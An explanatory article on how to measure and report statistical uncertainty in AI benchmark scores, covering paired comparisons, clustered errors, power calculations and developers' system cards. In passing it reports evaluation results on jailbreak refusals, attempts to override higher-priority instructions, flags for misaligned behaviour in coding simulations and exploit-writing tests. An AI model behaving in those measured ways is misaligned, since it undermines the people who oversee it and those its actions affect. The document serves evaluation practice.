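Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line tasks, with one Claude model under six settings for memory and processing power. Under the strictest setting, even a momentary spike in memory use above the recommended allowance could end an attempt. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% under that setting to 0.5% with no cap, and the score rose by 6 points.

Fewer crashes explain only part of the gain. Raising the allowance to three times the recommended level cut errors to 2.1% but did not change the score significantly, because most of the attempts that crashed would have failed anyway. Above that level, errors fell by another 1.6 points while the score rose by almost 4 points. The extra memory let the agent use previously impossible approaches, such as installing large software packages. Anthropic found a smaller effect on SWE-bench, where five times the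 memory raised the score by 1.54 points over 227 problems with ten attempts at each.

These are mostly systematic differences between set-ups. Ten runs on the same undersized machine may produce similar scores that are all too low, and the variance formula cannot detect this. Someone who compares two published scores without knowing the set-ups cannot separate such effects from luck or ability. Anthropic advises scepticism about leads of less than 3 points on these tests unless the set-ups are documented and match. It also recommends spreading runs over different times and days, which helps with temporary disturbances but not with a permanent memory limit.

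Anthropic says ordinary confidence intervals already span 1 to 2 points before these effects. Terminal-Bench has fewer than 100 tasks, so for a mid-range score, an interval that narrow must treat repeated attempts at the same task as independent. That interval may be right for those particular tasks, but for similar tasks in general, it would extend about 7 points on each side even with unlimited runs, if half the variance comes from differences between tasks.

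### Pass@1, pass@k and best-of-several scores

Pass@1 is the probability that a single attempt solves an item, averaged over the items. One run gives an estimate of it, and the average of ten runs gives a better estimate of the same quantity. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If a model solved item *i* in c_i of m runs, the estimates are

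pass@k = average over items of [1 − C(m − c_i, k)/C(m, k)]

pass^k = average over items of [C(c_i, k)/C(m, k)]

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose *b* runs from *a*. For an item solved in 3 of 10 runs, there are 45 possible pairs of runs. In 21 of them both runs failed and in 3 both succeeded, so pass@2 is 53% and pass^2 is 7%.

DeepSWE-preview had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. If every attempt at a problem gave the same result, all three figures would be 34.4%. If the agent had a 34.4% chance of solving each problem on every attempt, pass@5 would be 88% and pass^5 only 0.5%. The actual figures are in between because the agent reliably solves or fails some problems, while its results on others vary from run to run.

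Bjarnason and colleagues describe pass@k as an optimistic bound and pass^k as a pessimistic one. The two are separate quantities, each with its own standard error, rather than the ends of a confidence interval, so the gap between them does not close as evaluators add items or runs. Pass@k suits a user who can check every answer, for example with a proof checker, and keep one that works, while pass^k suits a user who needs the same task to succeed every time.

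Scoring models on many attempts instead of one can reverse their ranking. In one of Wang's examples, model A has a 10% chance of solving each question on any attempt, while model B always solves half of the questions and never solves the rest. B has the higher pass@1, 50% against 10%. With a reliable checker and enough attempts, A solves every question and B still solves half.

Developers may also report a score for a system that makes several attempts at each question and selects one answer, perhaps by majority vote. This score is legitimate for the whole system but not comparable with another model's pass@1. Wang points out that a model with a 60% chance of answering each question correctly and one with a 90% chance would both approach 100% with enough votes. The selected answers can still vary from run to run, and measuring that variation requires repeating the whole procedure.

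Reporting only the best of several complete runs presents luck as ability. The best of ten runs is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. Qwen3-32B averaged 23.9% on SWE-bench Verified with one scaffold, and its best run reached 26.4%. The exaggeration is much greater on a test as small as AIME'24, where the best of ten runs of the smallest DeepSeek-R1-Distill model would typically score about 36%, compared with its average of 28.7%. That is close to the 37.0% average of DeepScaleR, a version of the same model improved by further training.

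## Comparing two models, and how many items that takes

People use most published scores to rank models, so the uncertainty that usually matters is in the difference between two models' scores. When both models answer the same items, evaluators can often measure this difference more precisely than either score, but they lose that advantage if they only compare the models' separate confidence intervals.

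### Why overlapping intervals mislead

Readers often check whether two confidence intervals overlap and, if they do, conclude that the models may be equally good. Suppose model A scores 60% and model B scores 65%, each on 1,000 items. The 95% intervals are 57.0% to 63.0% and 62.0% to 68.0%, which overlap. Yet if the models answered separate sets of items, the standard error of the difference is

√(SE_A² + SE_B²) = √(1.55² + 1.51²) ≈ 2.16 points

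and its interval runs from 0.8 to 9.2 points, which excludes zero.

The overlap check is too strict because it adds the two margins of error, as if both scores were off by the full margin in opposite directions. With equal standard errors, the intervals separate only when the gap exceeds 3.92 standard errors of a single score, but a gap of 2.77 standard errors is enough to be significant. An evaluation with an 80% chance of detecting a gap would detect it only about half the time if evaluators waited for the intervals to separate.

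Two Bayesian frameworks for AI evaluation nevertheless check whether intervals overlap. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) advises declaring a difference only when the credible intervals do not overlap. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), which describes AISI's framework, gives the same advice and adds that two models perform equivalently if the narrower interval lies wholly inside the wider one. This addition is the more serious mistake, because having less data on one model widens its interval, making it more likely to contain the other. By this rule, GPT-5.5 and the older checkpoint of Mythos Preview, with 3 successes each in AISI's network attack, would count as equivalent, although the data allow a difference of 36 points in either direction. A Bayesian analysis can calculate the distribution of the difference itself, which evaluators can compare with the smallest difference that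 matters.

### Paired comparisons

In a paired comparison, evaluators subtract one model's score from the other's on every item, d_i = s_B,i − s_A,i, and treat the differences as the data. Their average d̄ is the gap between the two scores, and its standard error is

standard error = √(Σ(d_i − d̄)² / (n(n − 1)))

If items are marked right or wrong, each difference is +1, 0 or −1. Let q be the share of items that exactly one of the models solves, and δ the gap between the scores. The formula then becomes, for all but tiny tests,

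standard error = √((q − δ²)/n)

Suppose models A and B answered the same 1,000 items, and B alone solved 100 of them while A alone solved 50. The share of items on which only one model succeeded, q, is then 0.15, and B's lead in accuracy, δ, is 0.05. The standard error of that lead is 1.2 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval from 2.6 to 7.4 points. This interval is little more than half as wide as it would be if the models had answered separate sets of items.

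The gain comes from items that are easy or hard for both models. They make each score uncertain but hardly affect the difference. Miller describes the reduction as "free", since results on the same items are likely to be positively correlated even for unrelated models. It does require the result for each item, or at least the correlation r between the two models' results, which gives the same standard error:

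√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B)

Miller illustrates the method with results for two fictional models, "Galleon" and "Dreadnought". Galleon wins by 2.5 points on MATH but loses by 3.1 on HumanEval and by 2.7 on MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems in several languages. Only Galleon's win is statistically significant, because the paired interval runs from +1.2 to +3.8 on MATH but includes zero on HumanEval (−7.2 to +1.0) and MGSM (−6.1 to +0.7). Someone who just counted wins would choose Dreadnought, although neither of its wins is significant.

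The results show that Galleon is better at MATH, but not which model is better overall. Miller suggests that a careful analyst would tend to the opposite conclusion from the vote counter, but that goes too far, because the other two intervals include losses for Galleon that are larger than its gain on MATH.

For tests with 15 to 100 items, Arawjo recommends the Bonett–Price interval for right-or-wrong results. It adds one imaginary item that only A solves and one that only B solves, then applies the paired formula. In his simulations, its worst-case coverage was better than that of Bowyer and colleagues' Bayesian method for paired data. Bootstrap intervals for paired right-or-wrong results fell short of their stated coverage even with 100 items.

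### Items that share a passage, codebase or template

All these formulas assume that items are independent. But reading tests often have several questions about one passage, coding tests may take many tasks from one codebase, and test writers can produce dozens of mathematics problems from one template by changing the numbers. A model that misunderstands a passage will probably get several of the questions about it wrong, so ten questions about one passage provide less information than ten unrelated ones.

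Clustered standard errors, a technique from the social sciences, allow for this. If s_ic is the score on item *i* in cluster *c*, and s̄ is the overall score, then

clustered standard error = (1/n) × √(Σ_c [Σ_i (s_ic − s̄)]²)

The inner sum adds up the differences between each item's score in a cluster and the overall score. These differences largely cancel if results within the cluster are unrelated, so the formula gives roughly the ordinary standard error, but they accumulate if the results rise and fall together. For example, suppose a model scores 60% on 100 items, with five questions on each of 20 passages. If it always gets all five questions on a passage right or all five wrong, the clustered standard error is 11.0 points, the same as for 20 independent items, while the ordinary standard error is 4.9.

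Miller calculated both standard errors for Anthropic models on three real tests. The last column divides the number of items by the square of the ratio between them:

| Test | Items | Clusters | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error | Equivalent number of independent items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 1,000 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 2,900 |
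| MGSM (mathematics) | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 700 |

DROP has almost three times as many questions as RACE-H but gives a much less precise score. Its questions come in larger groups, about 16 to a passage, compared with three or four in RACE-H. In MGSM, each group is a single problem in ten languages.

To compare two models, evaluators apply the formula to the score differences on each item instead of the scores themselves. If a passage is equally hard for both models, its difficulty largely cancels out, so clustering widens the interval only if one model has an advantage on particular passages. The method needs a reasonable number of clusters, because the clustered standard error is a poor estimate when the tasks come from only five or six codebases.

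### How many items a comparison needs

The calculation behind medicine's optimal information size (OIS) also works for two models. Suppose that evaluators want an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 63%, with the usual 5% false-positive rate. If each model answers a separate set of items, the formula for two proportions gives

n per model = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.63 × 0.37) / 0.03²

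= 7.84 × 0.4731 / 0.0009 ≈ 4,100

If both models answer the same items and disagree on 15% of them, the variance of the item differences replaces the sum of the two variances:

n = 7.84 × (0.15 − 0.03²) / 0.03² = 7.84 × 0.1491 / 0.0009 ≈ 1,300

The evaluators therefore need 1,300 items in all, instead of 8,200. They can also solve the equation for δ to find the smallest gap that a test of fixed size can detect. With 100 shared items and the same disagreement,

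δ² = 7.84 × (0.15 − δ²)/100, so δ = √(1.176/107.84) ≈ 0.104

When two models are compared on 100 items and disagree on 15% of them, the true gap must be at least about 10 points to be detected with 80% power. This figure is approximate because only about 15 items separate the models. An observed gap becomes significant at about 7.5 points, so if the true gap is 3 points, any significant result in the right direction will exaggerate it at least twofold, as happens in small drug trials.

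The number of items depends mostly on the size of the gap and then on how often the models disagree:

| True gap, starting from 60% | Separate sets (items per model) | Shared items, 30% disagreement | Shared items, 15% disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 37,500 | 23,500 | 11,800 |
| 3 points | 4,100 | 2,600 | 1,300 |
| 5 points | 1,500 | 930 | 460 |
| 10 points | 350 | 230 | 110 |

Assuming 15% disagreement may be too low for single runs. If W is the average variance within items, two runs of the same model will disagree on average on a fraction 2W of the items. For the coding agent DeepSWE-preview, W was about 0.11, so two of its runs would disagree on about 22% of the problems.

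Miller's general formula separates this luck from real differences between the models:

n = (z_α/2 + z_β)² × (ω² + W_A/K_A + W_B/K_B) / δ²

Here ω² is the variance, across items, of the difference between the two models' success rates, and K_A and K_B are the numbers of runs. In one example he assumes 198 items, success rates spread evenly from 0% to 100% for both models, and a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' success rates. He reports that going from one run to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5.

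His value for ω² contains an arithmetic slip, because 1/12 + 1/12 − 2 × 1/24 equals 1/12, not 1/9. With the correct value, ten runs reduce the detectable difference by almost half, from about 12.9 points to about 6.8. This is a bigger gain than extra runs can bring to a single score under the same assumptions, because pairing has already removed much of the variation between items.

The error also affects Miller's advice that new tests should have at least 1,000 items, which assumes a 3-point gap between models and no random variation in scores between runs. The corrected formula gives about 730 items under those assumptions, but about 3,600 if each item gets a single right-or-wrong attempt, so the advice is not overly cautious.

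### Multiple comparisons on leaderboards

A leaderboard of nine models has 36 pairs to compare. If all nine were equally good and answered separate sets of items, the gap between the highest and lowest scores would look significant by the ordinary test 57% of the time. In one of Arawjo's examples, a developer who tests eight models with five prompts each has 40 combinations and 780 pairs.

Holm's procedure is a common correction. The analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, then multiplies the first by the number of comparisons, the second by one fewer, and so on. If an adjusted value is lower than the one before it, the analyst raises it to match. The procedure keeps the probability of even one false claim at or below 5%.

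Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, which describes a software library of that name, applied Holm's procedure in July 2026 to a table from Meta's Llama 3 report. The table gives the scores of nine models on the 14,042 questions of MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 69.4% for Llama 3 8B to 89.9% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking, three were not significant after correction for all 36 comparisons:

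| Higher-ranked model | Lower-ranked model | Gap | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | 0.8 points | 0.065 |
| Llama 3 70B | Nemotron-4 340B | 1.0 points | 0.065 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3 8B | 1.3 points | 0.065 |

The three p-values are identical because the procedure carried the largest adjusted value forward. Without correction, all three gaps would have been significant at the 5% level, with p-values of about 0.02 to 0.03. Someone who had planned to compare only Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o would have needed no correction and found a significant difference.

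A gap that fails this test is not necessarily noise, although Chandrahas suggests that the same analysis of any public leaderboard would show how many rank differences are noise. Meta had published only total scores, so he had to treat the models as if they had answered separate sets of questions. He acknowledges that a paired analysis would probably find fewer doubtful gaps. For example, if Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o disagreed on 10% of the questions, the uncorrected p-value for their gap would be about 0.003. However, he could not tell whether all nine scores came from the same test set-up, and differences in set-up alone could produce a gap of 1 point.

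Simple corrections for multiple comparisons can be too strict, because comparisons that share models and items are correlated. For tests with at least 30 items, Arawjo recommends the Romano–Wolf procedure, which accounts for this correlation. His software also puts statistically indistinguishable models in the same rank band, which discourages readers from treating a tie as a win.

### Two votes at the top of Chatbot Arena

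Some leaderboards rank models by preference. On Chatbot Arena, users see two models' answers to their question and vote for the better one. The site then fits a Bradley–Terry model, in which each model has a strength θ, and model *i* beats model *j* with probability

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_i − θ_j))

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of votes they could remove to change the top of a model ranking. They estimated how much each vote influenced the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and fitted the ranking again to confirm the change. Removing two of the 57,477 votes in a Chatbot Arena dataset was enough to change the top of the ranking.

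In both votes, GPT-4-1106-preview lost to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. Removing these two votes moves it from second place to first, ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview. Such upsets have a large influence on the ranking because the Bradley–Terry model assigns them a very low probability.

This resembles moving five events between the groups of the bisoprolol trial, and neither measures random error. Huang and colleagues deliberately chose the worst two votes to remove, and removing two at random would almost never change the order. Their result mainly indicates that the top two models were nearly tied, which a confidence interval for the difference would also show. The bisoprolol result was more alarming because a very large effect depended on so few events.

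The rankings from other preference datasets were more stable. In MT-bench, experts judged answers to 80 carefully written questions, and Huang and colleagues had to remove 92 of the 3,355 votes to change the top-ranked model. They suggest that the ranking was more stable because of the expert judges and better questions. A wider gap between first and second place could also be a reason, since MT-bench had only six models and they found that rankings are more fragile when scores are close.

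### Gaining precision without more items

Evaluators who cannot use 1,300 items can sometimes get more information from fewer, but this requires further assumptions. If the answer is a single token, as in a multiple-choice test, they can score the probability that the model assigns to the correct token instead of marking one sampled answer. Miller points out that this entirely removes random variation between runs. The method does not work when the model reasons at length before answering, so it cannot be used for most difficult tests.

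Item-response models, which come from educational testing, estimate a model's ability and each item's difficulty together. In a common version, the probability of success is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−a(θ − b))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a measures how sharply the item separates strong from weak models. The information that an item provides about θ is a²P(1 − P), which is greatest when P is 50%. One item that the model has an even chance of solving is worth about five similar items that it solves 95% of the time. Adaptive testing exploits this by choosing each new item to suit the current estimate of ability.

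The method assumes that a single ability explains performance and that item difficulties estimated from earlier models also hold for the new one. A model violates these assumptions if it is weak at easy items but strong at hard ones, or if it was trained on some of the answers. A short adaptive test gives evaluators few chances to notice such violations.

*Don't Pass@k* proposes a simpler kind of adaptation, in which evaluators add samples until the interval narrows to a width they chose in advance. This is much safer than stopping as soon as a difference becomes significant, but more attempts at the same items don't reduce the uncertainty from having few items.

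When another model grades the answers, it may prefer one model's style, such as longer answers, and pairing does not remove that bias. Arawjo found that the risk of false positives persists even when human and machine grades agree closely. Prediction-powered inference uses a small set of items that people have also marked to estimate the grader's bias and correct the comparison. If the squared correlation between the human and machine grades is 0.4, adding the machine grades gives about the same precision as having 1.5 times as many human marks. The method assumes that the evaluators chose the human-marked items at random.

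HiBayES uses partial pooling. Its hierarchical models assume that related results, such as a model's success rates in several domains, come from a common distribution, so each result also informs the others. Suppose a model solves 8 of 10 items in one domain, while its true rates across domains average 60% with a standard deviation of 10 points. The standard error of the 80% is 12.6 points. Weighting the domain's own result and the overall average by their precision gives

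(80/12.6² + 60/10²) / (1/12.6² + 1/10²) ≈ 68%

with a standard error of about 7.8 points. (HiBayES makes the adjustment on the log-odds scale and estimates the average and the spread from the data.) The gain in precision depends on the domain being a typical one. If the model really is exceptional there, perhaps at a dangerous skill, pooling will understate its ability.

Luettgau and colleagues illustrate HiBayES with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores on 1,257 coding items and 6,768 reasoning items. HiBayES gave 95% intervals of 44% to 49% for coding and 83% to 85% for reasoning. Textbook 95% intervals for the same scores are almost identical, because pooling changes little with this much data. The paper describes conventional error bars as misleadingly narrow by comparison, but those bars show one standard error, not a 95% interval.

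The prior matters more when there is little data. In this example, the prior for the spread between domains has a scale of 0.1 log-odds, or about 2.5 percentage points for rates near 50%, yet the two domains were 37 points apart. Thousands of items were enough to outweigh the prior, but ten per domain would not have been. Luettgau and colleagues answer the objection that priors are subjective by noting that analysts state them openly, and they recommend checking what a prior implies before using it.

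*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares these models with three simpler methods. On a test of agents, the models' estimates of the effect of extra reasoning were a quarter as sensitive to the amount of data as those from a bootstrap that resampled whole clusters. This stability is only partly reassuring, because a strong prior makes estimates stable whether or not they are right. The *HiBayES* documentation recommends the software for people who have already explored their data and understood the candidate models.

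### Items, disagreements and plausible gains

In the AI version of the OIS, items take the place of patients. Most patients receive only one of the treatments, but two models can attempt the same item without the first attempt affecting the second. A paired comparison therefore avoids the chance imbalance between groups that is a concern in small trials, though there is still a danger of paying attention only to the most striking results.

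In a paired comparison, precision depends on the number of disagreements, or items that exactly one model solves, rather than the number of events. In the example with 1,300 items, there are about 195 disagreements. Adding items that both models always solve lengthens the test but doesn't help distinguish the models. Luettgau and colleagues found that on most tasks in GAIA, a test of AI assistants, models either always succeeded or always failed, and they note that such tasks do little to distinguish models.

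The plausible effect is the weakest part of the analogy. In the MMLU table, the failure rate fell from 29.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 14.9% for GPT-4, a reduction of 49%, which exceeds GRADE's 40% limit for a plausible effect. Yet the evidence for this gain is ample, since the OIS for a 25% reduction from the same starting point is about 550 items per model. The same gain is a 20% rise in correct answers, so whether it exceeds the limit also depends on which outcome the rater counts as an event.

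Large gains are common between generations of AI models because developers change several things at once. A new model may use more computing power, more data and better training methods, while a drug usually adds one intervention to the care patients already receive. Test writers also aim for items that current models often get wrong, which leaves room for improvement. Scores also change fastest in the middle of the range. By the logistic formula, an improvement of 2 log-odds raises a score of 27% to 73%, but raises a score of 95% only to 99%.

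A fixed limit for implausible effects would therefore wrongly flag real gains between model generations. It makes more sense to judge a gain against the change made to the model. A rise of 15 points on a 30-problem test after a small change to training deserves the same suspicion as a dramatic drug trial result does under GRADE, and the Open-RS models' reported gains did largely disappear on repeated runs. The same rise between two generations is unsurprising. If it still seems too large, leaked answers or a changed test set-up may be more likely explanations than chance, and neither is a problem of sample size.

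## What developers report, and proposals for reporting uncertainty

To apply these methods, readers need developers to publish the number of items, the number of runs and, ideally, the result for each item. Most papers that introduce a benchmark for language models report no uncertainty. AI companies have begun to publish more error bars, but often without explaining what the bars mean.

### Surveys of benchmark papers

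*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced or substantially changed a language-model benchmark. Only 16.0% of them, or about 71 papers, used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The reviewers began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, published up to 2024, and used keywords and a language model to narrow these to 522. A team of 29 experts then chose the final 445 and coded them.

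If the papers were a random sample, the 95% interval for this share would be about 13% to 20%, but coding mistakes may cause more error than sampling. Two reviewers coded 46 of the papers, and their agreement beyond chance (kappa) averaged 0.52 across all questions. The survey also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review.

Bean and colleagues' 16% figure includes papers with error bars but no statistical test, so the share with a test may be lower. The figure is sometimes quoted as the share with tests, including in their own recommendations. A missing error bar also does not make a result wrong. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in AI evaluation, cautions that the 16% figure does not mean all reported differences are noise. For example, a lead of 20 points on 1,000 items is far larger than random error.

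*BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) scored 24 AI benchmarks against 46 good practices and found that 14 neither ran the same model several times nor reported significance or uncertainty. The other ten (42%) did at least one of these, compared with 16% in the later survey. *BetterBench* favoured widely used benchmarks and accepted repeated runs as sufficient, which probably explains much of the gap. On reporting statistical significance, the 24 benchmarks averaged 5.62 out of 15, where 5 means that the developers mention the practice without following it.

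The problem is older than today's language models. Chandrahas cites a 2018 survey by Dror and colleagues, who found that papers on language processing routinely ignored or misapplied significance tests. By 2026 researchers had plenty of suitable methods, but *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* still described adoption as uneven.

### System cards and evaluators' reports in 2026

Companies usually publish a system card with a new model to describe how they tested it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes 95% confidence intervals for the share of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round safety training) that the model refused. The text beside the table gives the confidence level but not the method for calculating the intervals. OpenAI generated half of the prompts with an attacker model that it had kept out of training, to test whether the new robustness extends to unfamiliar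 attacks. More prompts from this attacker would narrow the interval, but any claim about unfamiliar attackers in general would still be based on only one attacker.

The card's overview also reports a simulation with more than 54,000 coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The precision of this comparison depends on the number of flags, which the overview does not give. If Astra had 10 flags and Sol 20, the 95% interval for the ratio would run from 0.23 to 1.07, which includes 1, or no difference. With 100 and 200 flags, it would run from 0.39 to 0.64.

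Readers can sometimes work out the minimum size of a test from its score. OpenAI reports that Astra resisted 99.99% of attempts to make it disobey higher-priority instructions. If each attempt counts as a success or a failure, the test must have included at least about 6,700 attempts, because a single failure in a smaller test would have produced a lower score. To judge the score's precision, readers would also need to know how many of those attempts belonged to the same attack.

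The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 states that the model's results on election integrity were slightly lower than its predecessor's "but within the margin of error". In the same sentence, Anthropic describes the new model as slightly more even-handed on political prompts but gives no margin of error for that result. OpenAI similarly writes that Astra generally improved on tests with images and that its one regression, on hateful content, was not statistically significant. It does not say whether the improvements were significant.

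If developers apply statistics only to unwelcome differences, readers will get too favourable a picture. These two passages don't establish a general habit, and Anthropic also reports a slightly lower rate of harmless responses without playing it down. But in both passages, "not significant" is weak reassurance without a confidence interval for the difference, because a small test can easily miss a real regression.

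Launch announcements tend to be less formal. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), the model succeeded 39 of 40 times when asked to cut loading times across every page of a web app. The Wilson interval for 39 of 40 is 87% to 99.6%. However, the 40 could be attempts at the whole job or pages in a single attempt. The interval describes repeated attempts at one job in the first case, but in the second the pages are clustered items from one run. A customer could not use either result to estimate how often the model would succeed on other apps.

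Anthropic's main test of the model's behaviour is much larger, with roughly 2,000 scenarios, according to Franzen (2026) in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*. If a model never misbehaved in 2,000 independent scenarios, the upper 95% bound on its failure rate would be 0.15%, so a test of this size can provide evidence about fairly rare behaviour if the scenarios resemble real use.

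Outside evaluators often have much less to work with. METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, examined Opus 5.5 before its release to judge whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic. It used five tasks and had access for 10 business days. One of the tasks is a dataset of conceptual arguments, and more arguments would make that one result more precise, but the claim about AI research would still rest on five tasks. Even if a model succeeded at five out of five randomly chosen tasks, the Clopper–Pearson interval for its success rate would start at 48%. METR chose its tasks deliberately and calls the evaluation preliminary, so its conclusion depends more on expert judgement than on any calculation from those five results. (METR also discloses that Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.)

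AISI's reports on its simulated network attack give the number of attempts and the token limit for each, enough to calculate a confidence interval for results on that network. Comparisons are harder to interpret once other publications repeat them. R&D World's *How Opus 4.8 compares to Claude Mythos and GPT 5.5* reports that on AISI's expert hacking tasks GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% and Claude Mythos Preview 68.6%, "within overlapping uncertainty". Readers can't tell from overlap alone whether two models differ, but a gap of 2.8 points is hard to detect anyway. If the models' results differed on 15% of tasks, AISI would need about 1,500 shared tasks for an 80% chance of detecting the gap.

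The same article lists two results for GPT-5.5 on the simulated network, 2 of 10 attempts in April and 3 of 10 in later testing. Readers can combine them into 5 of 20 only if they know that the second set was entirely new and that the test conditions had not changed.

### What the proposals ask for

Miller's recommendations, which Anthropic summarised in 2024, cover both the calculation and the reporting of uncertainty:

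1. Publish a standard error with every score.
2. Use clustered standard errors when items share a source.
3. Reduce the luck in single attempts by averaging several answers to each question, or by scoring the probability of the correct answer.
4. Compare models question by question, and publish the difference with its standard error, confidence interval and correlation.
5. Calculate statistical power, to find out how many questions an evaluation needs or whether it is worth running at all.

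The fourth recommendation would help outside readers most, because they cannot work out the correlation from two total scores. Anthropic found that the correlation between leading models' results on popular tests was between 0.3 and 0.7. Testing two models on the same questions compares them as precisely as using separate sets 1.4 times as large if the correlation is 0.3, or 3.3 times as large if it is 0.7.

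Bean and colleagues ask benchmark creators to report the sample size, justify its statistical power and give an uncertainty estimate for every main score. If people grade the answers, the creators should also describe the graders and avoid reducing real disagreement among them to a single "correct" mark.

Reuel and colleagues put more weight on repeated runs. They recommend running each model several times and reporting the mean and variance, and they suggest that differences between models are genuine if they are large compared with the variation between runs of the same model. This approach is sound for a fixed set of items but ignores the uncertainty from which items happen to be in the test. They also repeat earlier advice that a benchmark should reliably detect an improvement of 1%. If that means one percentage point, detecting it would usually take more than 10,000 items, and few benchmarks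 are that large.

All of this is voluntary advice. NeurIPS, one of the six conferences in the 2025 survey, requires authors to state in a checklist whether they report error bars or other information about statistical significance and whether they explain it, but they can answer "no". Bean and colleagues' figure of 16% combines several conferences and years, so it cannot show whether the checklist has worked.

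NIST sought comments until March 2026 on benchmark practices that it has no power to impose. STREAM, a 2025 standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, is also voluntary. It covers what developers test, how they run the tests and how the results affect their decisions. In the European Union, signing the 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI is optional. The code calls for rigorous and reproducible evaluations. The AI Act is binding and requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them, but this duty does not extend to putting an error bar on every published score. Both surveys cover benchmarks from 2024 or earlier, so they cannot show whether STREAM or the EU code has changed what developers report.

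### Standard errors, intervals and graded bands

Developers who report uncertainty disagree about how to display it. A standard error is compact, and readers can combine two of them to test a difference. In *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, Arawjo agrees that developers should report standard errors but objects to drawing them as error bars. A bar of one standard error on each side contains the true value only about 68% of the time, but he argues that viewers assume it almost certainly does. He recommends drawing 95% intervals and always labelling them.

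An unlabelled bar can change a decision. Suppose a developer reports a score of 62% ± 2 points, and a buyer needs at least 59%:

| Meaning of "± 2" | 95% interval | Does it include 59%? |
|---|---|---|
| 95% confidence interval | 60.0% to 64.0% | No |
| One standard error | 58.1% to 65.9% | Yes |
| Standard deviation between ten runs | 60.6% to 63.4%, for these items only | No |

The number of items can help readers work out whether an error bar shows a standard error or a 95% interval. For a score of 62% with one right-or-wrong attempt per item, a bar of ± 2 points matches a standard error if the test has about 590 items, and a 95% interval if it has about 2,260.

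Arawjo gives several examples of poor labelling. Scale AI prints scores with a "±" that it doesn't explain, except to call it a "range" on its full leaderboard. The research organisation Epoch AI labels its error bars as standard errors in only two views of its data. METR is the only organisation he found that draws labelled 95% intervals. They appear on its chart of how long a task models can complete, but are so faint that viewers may not notice them.

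He also quotes an Anthropic label, "Error bars computed by bootstrap sampling within problems", and objects that it is unclear whether the bars are standard errors or confidence intervals. Taken literally, "within problems" means that Anthropic resampled the attempts at each problem but kept the set of problems fixed. Error bars computed this way would usually be too narrow for a claim about other, similar problems.

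Readers often use error bars to compare models. They can miss a real difference when 95% intervals overlap, and are more likely to claim a difference that doesn't exist when the bars show one standard error. If two one-standard-error bars just touch, the p-value for the difference is about 0.16, assuming the models have equal standard errors and answered separate sets of items. A small gap between these bars is therefore weak evidence that the models differ.

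Arawjo prefers a band that fades gradually. He cites a 2014 study by Correll and Gleicher, who found that people draw more accurate conclusions from fading bands than from bar charts with error bars. Viewers tend to read an error bar as if every value inside it were plausible and every value outside it impossible. Arawjo's band is solid across the 95% interval, then fades to 20% opacity at the limits of the 99% interval and 2% at the limits of the 99.9% interval. Correll and Gleicher tested a different kind of fading, based on the t-distribution, so their experiments support the general idea more than his design.

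A labelled 95% interval is the better choice for a single score, because anyone can compare it with a threshold. Developers who claim that one model beats another should instead plot the difference between the two scores and its confidence interval.

### The minimum a reader needs

Rating the imprecision of a result requires six pieces of information:

| Information | What it lets a reader do |
|---|---|
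| Number of items | Calculate an approximate interval from the score |
| Number of runs per item | Separate luck in single attempts from differences between items |
| Result for each item, or the correlation between models | Make a paired comparison |
| Which items share a source | Avoid counting related items as independent |
| Method and level of the interval | Know what the bar covers and whether the method suits the size of the test |
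| A threshold chosen before the results | Check that nobody picked the threshold to suit the outcome |

Readers can estimate the uncertainty in a result from only some of this information, as with ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit real software flaws. According to R&D World, Mythos Preview produced 157 working exploits of the intended kind for 898 flaws and GPT-5.5 produced 120, a lead of 4.1 percentage points. The 95% interval for that lead depends on the correlation between the two models' results. It would be 0.8 to 7.5 points with no correlation, 1.3 to 6.9 with a correlation of 0.3, and 2.3 to 6.0 with a correlation of 0.7.

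All three intervals exclude zero, so a reader doesn't need to know the correlation to conclude that Mythos Preview did better on this test. The correlation does matter if the smallest important lead is 2 points. The interval would also be wider if several flaws were in the same program. Each model used its own developer's coding tool, so the result compares two combinations of model and tool. GPT-5.5 led by 22 exploits to 12 on flaws in operating-system kernels, but the article does not give the number of such flaws, so a reader cannot calculate the two success rates.

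Evaluators can report all this in little space. Chandrahas's software produces a single line with the difference, its 95% interval, the p-value and the number of items. It computes these from a table that lists an item identifier, the model, the score, and optionally the subset and attempt number. Evaluators could add a column for the passage or codebase that each item comes from.

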